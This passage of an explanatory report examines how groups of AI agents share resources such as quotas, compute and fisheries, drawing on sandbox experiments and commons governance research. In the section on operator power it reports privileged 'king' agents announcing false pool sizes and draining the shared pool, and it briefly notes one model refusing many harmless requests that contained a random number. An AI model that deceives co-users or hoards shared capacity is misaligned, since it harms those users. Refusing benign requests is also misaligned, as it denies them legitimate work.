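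This describes the outcome, not how the agents reasoned. The researchers note that limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could produce the same outcome. Uncertainty about the length of the run could too. An agent that sees a 10% chance of the run ending after each round should also weight each round at 0.90 of the one before, and it would expect ten rounds, not the actual 24. The benchmarks are also approximate, because their households follow fixed policies over an endless future.

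### Do quotas and clusters drain the same way?

The researchers suggest that the same problem can arise with computing capacity and with rate-limited infrastructure "whose present use changes later availability". That condition excludes most ordinary rate limits. To see why, suppose the reserve at a ratio of 1.2 kept its capacity of 60 kWh and its starting level of 30 kWh, but gained a fixed 9.17 kWh every round. Agents that always tried to draw 11 kWh would use up the initial store by round 17 and then get 9.17 kWh a round. Over 24 rounds they would receive 250 of the 264 kWh they tried to draw.

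With logistic regrowth, and ignoring the damage to capacity, the same requests would empty the reserve in round 10. The agents would receive 102 kWh in total and nothing after that. If they limited themselves to 9.17 kWh a round, they would receive 220 kWh under either rule. That is more than double what they would get by overusing the regrowing reserve, but 30 kWh less than they would get by overusing the one with a fixed refill.

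A computing cluster has a threshold like the one in the sandbox experiments, but it does not collapse when demand passes that threshold. When more jobs arrive than the machines can finish, the queue grows while the machines do as much work as before.

Some quotas and computing pools meet the researchers' condition. Heavy use early in the month can exhaust a spending cap and leave nothing for weeks, although the total for the month stays the same. If refused requests count against the next allowance, agents can be shut out for as long as they keep retrying. In the shortage of 2026, customers kept rented processors because they feared they wouldn't get others, which left even fewer available to rent. This case is closest to the draining of the reserve, but the supply shrank because customers held on to the processors, not because they wore them out.

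### Last rounds

Sandbox games end, and an agent that knows when the game will end has no reason to save anything for afterwards. The fishing agents in the comparison could take 50 tons a month for 11 months and then all 100 tons in the last month, for a total of 650 tons instead of 600. GovSim's efficiency score gives no credit for catching more than 600 tons. The GPT-4-turbo agents in Curvo and colleagues' fishery caught exactly 600 tons, so they left the last 50 tons in the lake.

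Knowing which round is last can also make agents show less restraint earlier. If everyone expects the others to empty the lake in month 12, a ton left in month 11 returns only 0.4 tons to the agent that left it, so each agent does better by taking it. The same reasoning then applies to month 10, and so on back to the start. The agents in the energy reserve didn't know when the run would end, and they drew too much from the beginning, so a last-round effect probably doesn't explain their failure.

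The length of a game also determines whether restraint produces the larger catch. After two months, the group that asks for 75 tons has caught 125 tons, and the careful group has caught 100. After three months, the first group's total is still 125 tons, while the careful group's is 150. A two-month experiment would therefore make emptying the lake look like the better strategy.

Real resources rarely have a last round, but individual agents often stop using them. A crawler that has copied a site may never need it again, and an agent that runs for one night has no use for the next day's quota. A sandbox could represent this by having agents leave at different times while the resource continues. When a quota resets every hour, each hour also works like a last round, because unused requests expire. An agent that reserves some requests for emergencies should therefore release them in the last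 few minutes of the hour.

### Capacity that grows with demand

Operators often raise limits for customers who use more, whereas a lake doesn't get bigger when more people want fish. OpenAI and Anthropic do this automatically as an organisation builds a history of use. On Anthropic's API, the standard limit for Claude Opus 5 rises from 1,000 requests a minute in the lowest tier to 10,000 in the highest.

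Restraint can leave a group with less when the operator responds to unmet demand by increasing supply. Suppose the bucket's operator sees unmet requests and raises the refill from 50 to 75 after round six. The group that keeps asking for 75 then receives 800 units over the 12 rounds. A group that limits itself to 50 receives 600 and gives the operator no sign that it needs more. The same policy also lets an organisation qualify for a higher limit by making requests it has no use for.

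Raising users' limits doesn't add machines, so if a provider raises them for its heaviest users while its processors are full, the extra requests slow down everyone else. New data centres take years to build, so a sandbox that covers a single day should keep computing capacity fixed, while one that covers several years should let capacity follow demand. Agents also have to notice and use the new capacity, which the groups in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) often failed to do.

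Human attention is harder to expand. A software project can recruit reviewers, but its current maintainers have to train them, which leaves them less time for reports. A project that waits until its maintainers are overloaded may no longer have time to recruit anyone.

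## What agents can see of the resource, and how late

Agents can respond to a shortage, or to new capacity, only once they know about it. Five kinds of information affect how well they can do so:

- the stock, or how much is available now
- the recovery rule, such as the doubling of the fish in GovSim's lake
- how much other users take
- the agent's own effect on the stock
- the age of the report that contains these figures

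Agents in most sandboxes get several exact figures about the resource. GovSim's agents know the stock and every past catch, and Yuan and colleagues kept both figures when they removed the discussion between agents. In the fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents also know the largest population the lake can support. Agents in some other sandboxes know less. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026), they see only the combined result of everyone's past choices and don't know how many rivals they have.

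The six real resources usually show an agent less:

| Resource | Stock | Recovery rule | Others' use | Own effect | Age of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API quotas | Often exact, but hidden in some shared pools | Published | Only within the total | Its own request count | Current at the last reply |
| Computing capacity | Queue often visible on clusters, hidden at model providers | Fixed hourly capacity, seldom published by providers | Partly visible on clusters | Its own usage, not the delay it causes | Seconds to minutes |
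| Web bandwidth | Hidden, apart from slow replies and errors | Rarely stated | Hidden | Data downloaded, not the host's cost | Seconds for errors, months for lost contributors |
| Auctions | Each slot or tender as it opens | New slot with each page view | Sometimes the winning price | Whether it won and what it paid | One auction |
| Market liquidity | Posted offers, which traders can cancel | Unknown | Trades and offers, usually without names | The price of its own trades | Under a second, plus the agent's thinking time |
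| Human attention | Hidden | Unknown | Mostly hidden | A verdict or silence | Days to months |

Operators don't always have current information either. *Balanced allocation* (2026) points out that a program that distributes requests among servers around the world may have outdated figures for some of them.

### How an old report can empty a lake

GovSim's agents can safely catch half the stock each month, but only if they know the current stock. Suppose the figure they receive is a month old. In the first month they take 60 tons from the full lake by mistake, and from then on they carefully take half of what the report shows:

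| Month | Actual stock | Reported stock | Catch | Left in the lake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

If h(t) is the stock in month t, the agents catch h(t − 1)/2, and so

h(t + 1) = 2 × [h(t) − h(t − 1)/2] = 2h(t) − h(t − 1)

The stock therefore falls by 20 tons every month until none is left. With a current report, the agents would have caught 40 tons in the second month and the stock would have stayed at 80 tons.

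An old report overstates the stock when it is falling and understates it when it is rising. When the stock is rising, agents may leave capacity unused because they don't know it has come back.

### A server that had recovered

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, published in November 2026, Takahiro Ezaki, Naoto Imura and Katsuhiro Nishinari tested this with 16 agents and two simulated servers. Each agent had one job to finish within four rounds. In each round it could send the job to server A or server B, or wait. B could run two jobs a round. A was down for the first two rounds and could then run six. When a server received more requests than it could handle, a lottery decided which ones it accepted, and the rejected agents had to try again.

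The agents could have finished all 16 jobs by doing two in each of the first two rounds, eight in the third and four in the last. But their status report was two rounds old, so it still showed A's capacity as zero in both rounds after A recovered.

The researchers then added 69 words to the instructions, explaining that A might be unavailable at first, could recover once to a capacity of six and would then stay available. They did not reveal when A would recover or tell the agents to try it. GPT-6-Luna agents, which could also see how many requests had succeeded in the previous round, missed 60.9% of deadlines without this explanation and 6.8% with it. A reminder of similar length about the existing rules lowered the figure only to 51.6%.

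In a more controlled test, a program sent every unfinished job to B for two rounds and hid the request counts. The 12 remaining agents then chose for themselves. Without the description, GPT-6-Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 agents never tried A in 1,152 decisions. With it, they still almost never tried A when a compact report gave one observation time for both servers. A longer report gave each server its own observation time and labelled the figures as delayed. With this report and the description, 58.3% of Luna agents and 99.3% of Haiku agents tried A. The separate observation times accounted for most of the increase. The agents needed to know both that A could recover and that the zero might be out of date.

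### Nine jobs and two servers

The researchers also tested what agents do with someone else's discovery. They arranged for one job to succeed at A, which left nine agents with one round to go, and showed the success to only some groups. Among groups that had the description and the longer report, showing the success raised the share of agents choosing A from about a quarter to 98% for Luna and 100% for Haiku.

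If m agents choose A and b choose B, then

jobs completed = min{m, 6} + min{b, 2}

Nine agents complete eight jobs when seven choose A and two choose B. In every Haiku group, all nine chose A, so they completed six jobs and left B idle. Each agent had a 6 in 9 chance of success, but any one of them would have been certain to succeed by switching to B.

The agents would have done better by choosing at random with the right odds. If each picks A 81% of the time, its chance of success is also 81% at either server, so no agent can gain by changing its odds on its own. In this mixed equilibrium, the group completes an average of 9 × 0.81 = 7.29 jobs. The highest average for nine independent choices is 7.40 jobs, when each agent picks A 74% of the time. Neither average reaches eight, because too many agents sometimes pick the same server.

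In a comparison of five models, Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agents sent nearly all their requests to server A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88. Telling Luna and Haiku agents that nine of them remained did not solve the crowding problem. Crowding did no harm when only six jobs were left or when the agents could retry in another round.

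### Why different numbers helped

Nine copies of a model that read the same text have the same odds of giving each answer. To make the copies differ, the researchers gave agents a random number between 0 and 1 without explaining what it was for. Of the eight jobs they could have completed, the groups completed on average:

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different number for each |
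|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

In a separate test, Sol agents always chose A when their number was below 0.7, and chose B two times in three when it was higher. Among nine agents with different numbers, a few will usually have a high one and go to B, whereas agents that share one number tend to go the same way. The overall share of requests to A was almost identical in the two conditions, so the gain came from agents in the same group splitting between A and B.

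Haiku agents ignored the number, and in the five-model comparison Opus refused a third of the requests that contained one. An explicit rule was more reliable for some models. When told to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, Sol and Haiku agents followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. An operator that can see all the jobs could instead assign seven to A and two to B.

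### How delay produces swings

Delay can also make agents rush back and forth between two resources. Suppose two servers, A and B, can each finish 50 jobs a minute, and agents send 80 new jobs a minute to whichever had the shorter queue in the last report. Both queues start almost empty, with A's slightly shorter. If the next report comes after five minutes, A has about 150 jobs waiting and B has been idle most of the time. The agents then all switch to B. A clears its queue in three minutes and is idle for two, while 150 jobs pile up at B before the agents switch back. If reports came every minute, the longest queue would be about 30 jobs, and if the jobs were split evenly, there would be no queue.

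Long before language models, Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* studied this problem by simulating 100 servers running at 90% of capacity. With current information, joining the shortest queue was the best strategy tested, but even a short delay made it worse than picking a server at random. Picking two servers at random and joining the one with the shorter reported queue worked well over a wide range of delays. Performance also improved greatly when jobs saw reports of different ages, because jobs that arrived together no longer all chose the same server. The random numbers helped Sol and Gemini for the same reason.

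This kind of herding can happen without anyone copying anyone else. *Randomized Routing to Remote Queues* (2025) distinguishes it from an information cascade, in which people see what others chose and ignore their own evidence.

In the El Farol problem, which has the same structure, each person decides whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't too crowded. If everyone expects it to be empty, everyone goes and it is crowded. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave groups of three or four agents a resource with room for one or two. Groups of larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Random requests would have overloaded it in 25.9% of rounds with three agents and one place, and in 31.25% with four agents and two places. But the groups were tiny, and the comparison between model sizes was not fully controlled.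 The agents also had little reason to prevent overloads, because they scored as well by staying away from an overloaded resource as by using one with room.

More information can reduce crowding up to a point and then increase it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT-5.4-mini agents choose between two identical roads every day. If the agents split evenly, each trip took 60 minutes. Every agent knew its own recent travel times, and some groups also received a daily message:

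| Daily message | Average travel time |
|---|---:|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers might follow it | 95 minutes |

Without a message, nearly all the agents changed roads every day. With the warning, about 96% stayed on the crowded road because they expected the others to leave it. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road took 95 minutes and could have cut this to 26 by switching. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also followed the tip less when they got the warning, but did not stay on one road in the same way. Groups of people given the same warning stayed close to an even split.

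The warning helped when only some agents received it. In groups of 20, when five agents received the warning and the other 15 saw yesterday's travel times, the average travel time fell from 71 minutes to 65.

### What people do when they don't know the stock

*Resource dilemmas with environmental uncertainty and asymmetric players* (Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman, 1990) describes an experiment in which groups requested points from a common pool. Each player made a request privately, and if the requests added up to more than the pool held, nobody got anything. The pool held 500 points on average, but the players knew only the range of possible sizes. *Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas* (Mantilla, 2018) reports that groups of five asked for more when this range was wider.

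Part of this increase makes sense for a selfish player. If all five know the pool holds 500 points, they can ask for 100 each. Now suppose it is equally likely to hold any amount from 250 to 750. A player who asks for x points can then expect

expected points = x × (750 − total requests)/500

as long as the total is between 250 and 750. If each player chooses the x that is best for itself, all five ask for 125. Their total of 625 fits the pool only a quarter of the time, so each gets 31 points on average. If each asked for 75, the total would fit three-quarters of the time and each would average 56. With a wider range, a large request has more chance of succeeding, and each player bears only part of the risk it creates for the group.

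Selfish calculation may be only part of the explanation. The players also guessed that the pool was larger when the range was wider, and uncertainty may weaken the norm of taking equal shares. Mantilla reviewed 33 experiments and found that uncertainty about the resource made most groups less efficient. Uncertainty about how fast a resource grows also led people to take more.

Spencer, Bonfrisco and Russell (2025), in *Appropriation behaviour predicted by environmental uncertainty, but not social uncertainty*, ran a repeated game with 83 pairs of players. The pool refilled completely if the pair took no more than half of it. Players who knew it held 100 units took an average of 30.1 each before they first depleted it. Those who knew only that it held between 80 and 120 took 39.4, and their games ended sooner. Once the pool had failed to refill, players learned its true size, and the two groups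 no longer differed clearly. The players were mostly psychology students and were not playing for money.

In *Does information matter in the commons?*, people who didn't know the formula for their earnings took about as much in total as people who did. Participants could learn from experience because the resource was the same size every round and they saw their results each time. An agent that sends one bug report and never finds out what happened to it can't learn this way.

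A warning may not substitute for seeing how much of the resource is left. In one experiment Mantilla describes, people drawing water from a reservoir of unknown size were warned that it was almost exhausted. They took less for three rounds, then went back to their old level when the water didn't run out.

### Telling one's own use from everyone else's

An agent that can see only the total can't easily learn how much its own restraint helps. Suppose ten agents share a quota and each agent's use typically varies by 20 requests a round. If the variations are independent, the other nine agents' combined use typically varies by 20 × √9 = 60 requests. An agent that cuts its own use by 10 requests a round would need nearly 300 rounds before the change and as many after it to see the effect clearly in the total. If it knows how the quota works, it can instead calculate the effect from its own request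 count, but it can't calculate its effect on a maintainer's patience this way.

*I blamed the agents for my rate limit* (PHP Boy Scout, 2026) describes a case on the code host GitLab. More than 20 agent sessions shared the blogger's account, which kept reaching its rate limit. GitLab's replies included the number of requests counted against the account, but not which session had sent them. The blogger blamed the agents and began giving them separate accounts. The next morning the original account reached its limit again, although the agents had been idle all night.

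A trace showed that the requests came from the developer's own browser. Each page of proposed code changes generated an estimated 25 to 35 requests, and the developer had been opening several pages at once. The program that checked the counter every ten seconds used another 6% of the allowance. Agents can use up a resource just by checking how much is left. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue did this on a much larger scale.

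Blaming other users can also weaken restraint. In another experiment in Mantilla's review, people decided how much to take from what earlier players had left. They split the remainder equally with the last player if they believed the previous player had not known the pool's size. If they believed the previous player had known, they took more for themselves when little was left and were more generous when there was plenty. An agent that wrongly blames others for a shortage might also take more, though the experiment tested only people.

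Knowing who caused a shortage doesn't help if the effects come too late. Mantilla also describes fishery experiments in which each player had sole rights to the fish. Some still overfished, because they reacted to immediate results and overlooked slower changes in the stock.

### Applying a visible sandbox to a hidden resource

A sandbox that shows the exact stock will probably make agents look more restrained than they would be if the stock were hidden. GovSim's agents did better when they had a figure for the safe catch, and people took more when they were unsure of the stock. This overestimate is likely to be largest for human attention and for the readers and editors behind a website, since these can decline for months before a sender or crawler notices. It should be small for an API quota if every reply includes the remaining allowance.

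Agents with an old report may also leave a recovered resource unused, while agents in a fully visible sandbox would return to it at once. People can also become more careful when they don't know how many others are drawing on a resource. Mantilla found that they asked for less in this case, but asked for more when they were uncertain about the size of the pool.

Showing agents more information about a resource doesn't always help them share it. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, when both servers were working, Luna agents that saw the previous round's request counts all chose A. The ten that failed then all moved to B, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to A. Jobs waited an average of 1.25 rounds, compared with 0.83 when the counts were hidden. In another test, the recovered server could run only three jobs, and news of a success there lowered the number of jobs completed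 from 4.71 to 3.75 because too many agents went to that server.

Information about other users has mixed effects too. In *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons* (2013), people who could see more of each other's actions used up the resource faster at first. But when groups couldn't communicate, results declined faster in those with less information.

Researchers could run the same sandbox with the stock visible, hidden or reported late, changing one condition at a time. They should also compare runs where all agents get the same report with runs where agents get reports of different ages. Agents that do badly when they all receive the same outdated report may do much better when some receive it earlier than others.

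## Who sets the rules of use

Under open access, as in Hardin's pasture, no owner or rule limits use, so an agent can take all of a resource even if it knows exactly how much is left. Under self-government, as in the long-lived fisheries Ostrom studied, the users agree on limits and enforce them. Under operator control, an operator sets limits without needing the users' agreement and can refuse service. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this distinction to shared AI resources, including allocations of computing time, and argues that private ownership and top-down regulation aren't the only ways to protect them.

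These arrangements differ in which rights the users hold. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, lists five: access (entering), withdrawal (taking something), management (regulating use), exclusion (deciding who else may use the resource), and alienation (selling or leasing any of these rights). An API customer normally has only access and withdrawal rights, while the members of a fishing village may also have management and exclusion rights.

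| Resource | Who sets the limits | What users can do about them |
|---|---|---|
| API quotas | The provider, then the account's owner | Object, apply for more or switch provider |
| Computing capacity | The model provider or the cluster's managers | Object, pay for a reservation or go elsewhere |
| Web bandwidth | The host, if it can recognise visitors | Ignore many of the rules |
| Auctions | The platform or buyer, within competition law | Decline to bid |
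| Market liquidity | Exchanges and regulators, but most traders choose whether to quote | Withdraw their own offers |
| Human attention | The readers, or nobody for an ordinary email address | Ignore requests to stop, or write elsewhere |

In a self-governing fishery, the people who fish also make the rules. Some of the resources that AI agents share fit this pattern only partly. Colleagues who share an API account can agree on how to divide their allowance, but the provider sets its size. Atlassian changed parts of its plan for app quotas after developers objected, but it made the decision alone. The maintainers of curl decide how to use their own time, and the people who send them reports have no vote.

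### Ostrom's eight principles in software

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful fisheries, forests and irrigation systems had in common, and gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. The eight design principles describe broader features of the systems that lasted. An operator can build some of them into software:

| Principle | Can software supply it? | Do users have a voice? |
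|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | Yes, with accounts, but poorly on an open website | Rarely, since the operator decides whom to admit |
| 2. Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Partly, since prices can follow use but a meter can't tell which work matters | They can explain their needs |
| 3. Users take part in changing the rules | It can count votes, but the operator has to accept the result | Seldom more than a right to comment |
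| 4. Monitoring by users or by people accountable to them | It can measure use but can't make the operator accountable | Little, and many see only their own use |
| 5. Penalties that start low and rise | Yes, as with Maven Central's lengthening blocks | Usually none |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Partly, since someone has to judge unusual cases | Only if staff answer appeals |
| 7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to make rules | No, this takes a law, a contract or the operator's consent | Only where the operator grants it |
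| 8. Several layers of organisation for larger systems | Yes, with caps for organisations, projects and users | The account's owner can set rules for one layer |

The evidence for these principles comes from communities that manage natural resources. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, coded 91 studies and 77 cases. A case supported a principle if management succeeded with the principle present or failed with it absent. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones. The link with success was weakest for the eighth principle, where it was significant only at the 10% level. These results don't show whether a principle still helps when an operator supplies it without the users' participation.

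Some of Ostrom's other evidence suggests that participation matters. In a database of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, farmer-run systems generally outperformed government-run ones. The farmers met regularly, appointed monitors and penalised people who broke their rules. In an experiment in Colombian villages, some groups could discuss how much time to spend in a shared forest, while others received a rule that set the best amount. The groups with the imposed rule took more from the forest than the groups that talked.

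The imposed rule was weakly enforced, though, because the chance of an inspection was only 1 in 16 per round. At those odds, the fine would have to exceed $16 for the expected loss to outweigh a $1 gain from breaking the rule. An API meter checks every request and refuses the excess, so the village result is weak evidence about rate limits. It is more relevant to Wikimedia's published limit for media downloads, which depends mostly on goodwill.

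### Can an operator prevent the tragedy?

The best argument against applying the sandbox results to digital resources is that a tragedy of the commons can't occur once an operator is in charge. An operator can count requests, charge for them and cut off anyone who takes too much. In GovSim, nobody can do any of this, so the agents drain their shared lake.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) also favour enforced limits. They argue that voluntary restraint fails because organisations whose agents hold back lose out to those whose agents don't. They recommend prices, quotas and automatic circuit breakers. In one of their examples, a team of agents uses up a daily API credit long before it resets. But a single organisation hands out that credit and could simply divide it among the agents.

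The argument assumes that the operator can see the harm. A provider's counts of requests and tokens may look normal while a group wastes its allowance, as in Paliskara and colleagues' overnight test. Even overload can go unnoticed, as when a scraper did not show up in Wikimedia's traffic sample.

The operator also has to know whose use to restrict. That is easy when users have paid accounts, but very hard when two million addresses send two or three requests each.

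Even an operator that can identify the user may earn more by doing nothing. Suppose a customer's burst of requests brings the operator $100 in profit and costs other customers $300 in delays. If those customers respond by withdrawing business worth a fifth of their loss, the operator loses $60 and is better off allowing the burst. If they withdraw half, it loses $150 and should stop the burst. On financial grounds alone, it should intervene only when

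share of the harm that returns to the operator × harm to others > profit from the use

An operator bears little of the damage if its customers have nowhere else to go or can't tell why the service is slow. Wikimedia bears nearly all of the damage from scrapers because it pays for the machines they keep busy, so it has good reason to block them. A code host is little affected by a bad pull request, which mostly burdens the maintainer who reads it. GitHub has still given maintainers ways to limit pull requests, so operators sometimes act on problems that mainly affect others, but we can't count on it.

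The argument works well for a provider that protects its own servers from a paying customer, but badly for a plausible email that only the reader can recognise as worthless.

### Quotas, extra accounts and the operator's own use

Where operators prevent overuse, users compete for larger quotas instead. They can ask for exemptions, make unnecessary requests to qualify for a higher limit, or open more accounts. If the limit is 100 requests per account, a firm with 50 accounts can make 5,000. Atlassian closes one version of this loophole by counting copies of an app together, and fair-share scheduling does something similar for agents on one account.

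An operator that gives larger quotas to agents with good scores for behaviour could end up rewarding those that manipulate the score. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a study by Gallego in which agents found ways to exploit measures of social welfare without improving welfare.

The operator may also want the resource for itself. Anthropic, for example, divides one pool of computing between its customers and its own research. Borah's experiments test an extreme form of the operator's power in three versions. In the first, one of the four agents is a "boss" that sees what the other three take before choosing, but can take no more than $30, the same limit as theirs. In the second, a "king" also moves last but has no such limit. In the third, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

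Across eleven models, the average survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than in groups of equals, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who also controlled the information. GPT-5 groups lasted all 12 rounds in every run with a boss but an average of 3.8 rounds with a king. In the six models Borah examined for honesty, kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds.

Emptying the pool was a poor choice even for a selfish king, except in the last round. Suppose the other three leave $60. The king earns 60/3 = 20 by taking it all and 60/4 = 15 by leaving it, so taking it all earns 5 more in that round. But the $60 the king leaves doubles to $120, and if the others take the same amounts again, the king can earn at least another 15 in every remaining round.

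The word "king" probably didn't cause the greed, since calling the agent "Agent D" made no clear difference in the two models tested. A comparison with people is less reliable. Borah reports that human kings in an earlier one-round experiment took an average of $18.16 and GPT-4o kings took $17.40. In the same table, the human players before the king left only $13.41 in the pool. That can't be right, because three players who can take at most $30 each must leave at least $30 of the original $120.

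Most operators earn money when other people use the resource, which gives them a reason for restraint that Borah's kings lack. Their customers can also sometimes leave, as Retool did, while the other agents in Borah's games can't leave, talk or retaliate. The finding about kings is most relevant to an operator that competes with customers for capacity and whose customers can't easily switch. Even for that kind of operator, the finding supports only the direction of the effect, not its size.

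### Agents that write their own laws

GovSim's agents can agree on a catch limit but can't enforce it. In September 2026, Gregory Rehm of Meta gave them that power in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* Each round, after fishing and discussion, an agent may propose a law written as a short program. Software tests the law on a copy of the game and shows the voters a summary of its effects. A law with majority support takes effect automatically and stays in force. It can cap catches, impose fines, move fish between agents' accounts or remove an agent from the group.

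Each of the five agents needs seven units of fish a round. An agent that falls short uses its savings and, once these run out, starves and leaves the game for good. The fish double each round as in GovSim, but in two of the three versions the lake's capacity shrinks over time. A group counts as intact if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves, even if it has removed members by law.

| Fishery | Final sustainable catch | Needed for five agents | Intact without laws | Intact with laws |
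|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough over the whole game | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Each percentage comes from 40 runs, five with each of eight models. In the abundant fishery, 15 of the 40 matched pairs of runs had different outcomes, and the group with laws did better in 12 of them. On its own, that result has a p-value of 0.035, which would normally count as significant. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.211. The laws may have helped, but chance is also a reasonable explanation. When fish were scarce, there was no significant gain even before the correction.

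The agents proposed 2,171 laws and passed 531. Nearly half of the proposals capped catches, and 35.4% of those passed. Proposals whose preview named an agent to be removed made up 16.9% of the total, but only 1.6% of them passed. In the poorest fishery, a full lake could still feed four agents, so removing one would have been enough. Yet 91 of the 118 such proposals there would have removed at least two agents at once.

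The models' votes depended heavily on how the ballot described a removal. Rehm asked the models to vote on different versions of one removal law. They approved it 8.3% of the time when the preview named an agent who would leave at once, and 54.7% of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview showed nobody leaving. Many voters in the second case mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so they had noticed it.

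A shared treasury of 100 units raised the intact rate in the poorest fishery from 2.5% to 27.5%. Ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. If the lake stayed healthy, the treasury could cover the final shortfall of seven units a round for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts, but 29 of the 40 groups still failed. The agents had to pass a law before spending any of the treasury. Longer reasoning also raised the rate to 27.5%, but every successful group had removed members. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised the rate to 15%, not a statistically significant improvement.

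Elected leaders may also help, even when they can't enforce their policies. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), candidates in a GovSim fishery proposed policies and the other agents voted for one of them. The winner's policy guided the group, but each agent still chose its own catch. Elected leadership increased survival time by 128.6% and a measure of group welfare by 55.4%. However, some candidates were told to value the group's reward, while ordinary agents had neutral instructions, so part of the gain may come from adding those candidates.

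### Fines, contracts and mediators

In the laboratory experiments that Ostrom describes, people could pay to fine others who overused a shared resource. The fines raised the group's earnings before costs, but people used them so often that net earnings fell. Groups that could talk and then chose their own system of fines did much better, reaching 90% of the best possible earnings after subtracting the fines. Those groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, since they had chosen to adopt the system.

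Language models seem to benefit even less from such fines. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested them in a game where players contribute to a common fund and can then pay to punish one another. Allowing punishment slightly reduced the models' contributions, whereas it sustains contributions among people. Agents that contributed more also received more punishment, so the fines gave them no reason to contribute more.

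Automatic payments worked better in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models in four social dilemmas. In these games, each player gains by being selfish, but everyone does better if all cooperate. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing.

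Now suppose a contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 2. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 − 2 = 1 and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 2, from the payment. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. In the experiment, the agents proposed contracts themselves, voted to select one and decided whether to accept it.

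On a scale from 0% (the payoff when everyone defects) to 100% (the payoff when everyone cooperates), the average payoff was 80% with contracts, 70% when agents could let a mediator with a published plan choose for them, 59% when the same agents met repeatedly, and 7% with none of these arrangements. Of the three, the mediator is most like an operator, but the agents voted for its plan and could decline to let it choose for them.

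Contracts divided the gains unequally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the full-cooperation payoff under contracts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues note that Claude was sometimes too generous. A firm whose agent bargains badly could therefore lose out under a contract that benefits the group.

### Designing a quota

Deployed agents rarely vote on the rules they work under. An account's owner can cap an agent's use without the agent's consent, so Rehm's survival rates don't predict how well a quota will work. The votes on removal would matter more if a platform let agents decide which of them lose access. The designer would then have to test the ballot's wording about removal, since it alone could decide the result.

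Other findings can be applied without any voting. Borah's results support a firm limit on what the operator or a privileged agent can take for itself, especially if it chooses last. Rehm's treasury suggests keeping a reserve for urgent work, with a rule for releasing it set in advance. CoopEval suggests that compensation for overuse should be automatic. For example, if two teams share 1,000 requests a day equally and one uses 600, the account's owner could transfer 100 requests from that team's allowance to the other team's the next day. Leaving agents to punish one another looks less promising.

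The designer can't learn from any of these experiments how large the quota should be, because that depends on the machines and the work. The experiments also don't test whether a firm would open extra accounts or move to another provider if it disliked the limit.

Rehm compared groups that could pass laws with groups that had none, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of having a rule from the benefit of choosing it. Researchers could test this by giving one group a cap that another group had voted for. The farmers and villagers Ostrom studied had to decide whether to obey the rules, and having a say in them may have made them more willing. Agents can't exceed a limit when software refuses every request above it, so voting could help mainly by producing a better limit or a better order of priority.

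## How many agents share it, and whether they can be recognised

GovSim's five agents know one another's names and see every catch. A website or a model provider's processors may serve thousands of agents that can't see one another. Group size changes what an agent gains by using less, even if every agent has the same character.

### Five users and 500

Suppose 500 agents share a lake a hundred times the size of GovSim's, so that each can still safely catch 10 tons a month. While the lake is below its cap, each ton caught reduces the next month's stock by two tons. The table's figures apply if agents split the fish evenly.

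| | 5 agents | 500 agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| An agent's own share of the two-ton loss | 0.4 tons | 0.004 tons |
| Months until a ton left in the lake pays the agent back | 3 | 9 |
| Cost to an overfisher if one neighbour retaliates by taking 10 extra tons | 4 tons | 0.04 tons |
| Typical variation in the total catch | 4.5 tons | 45 tons |

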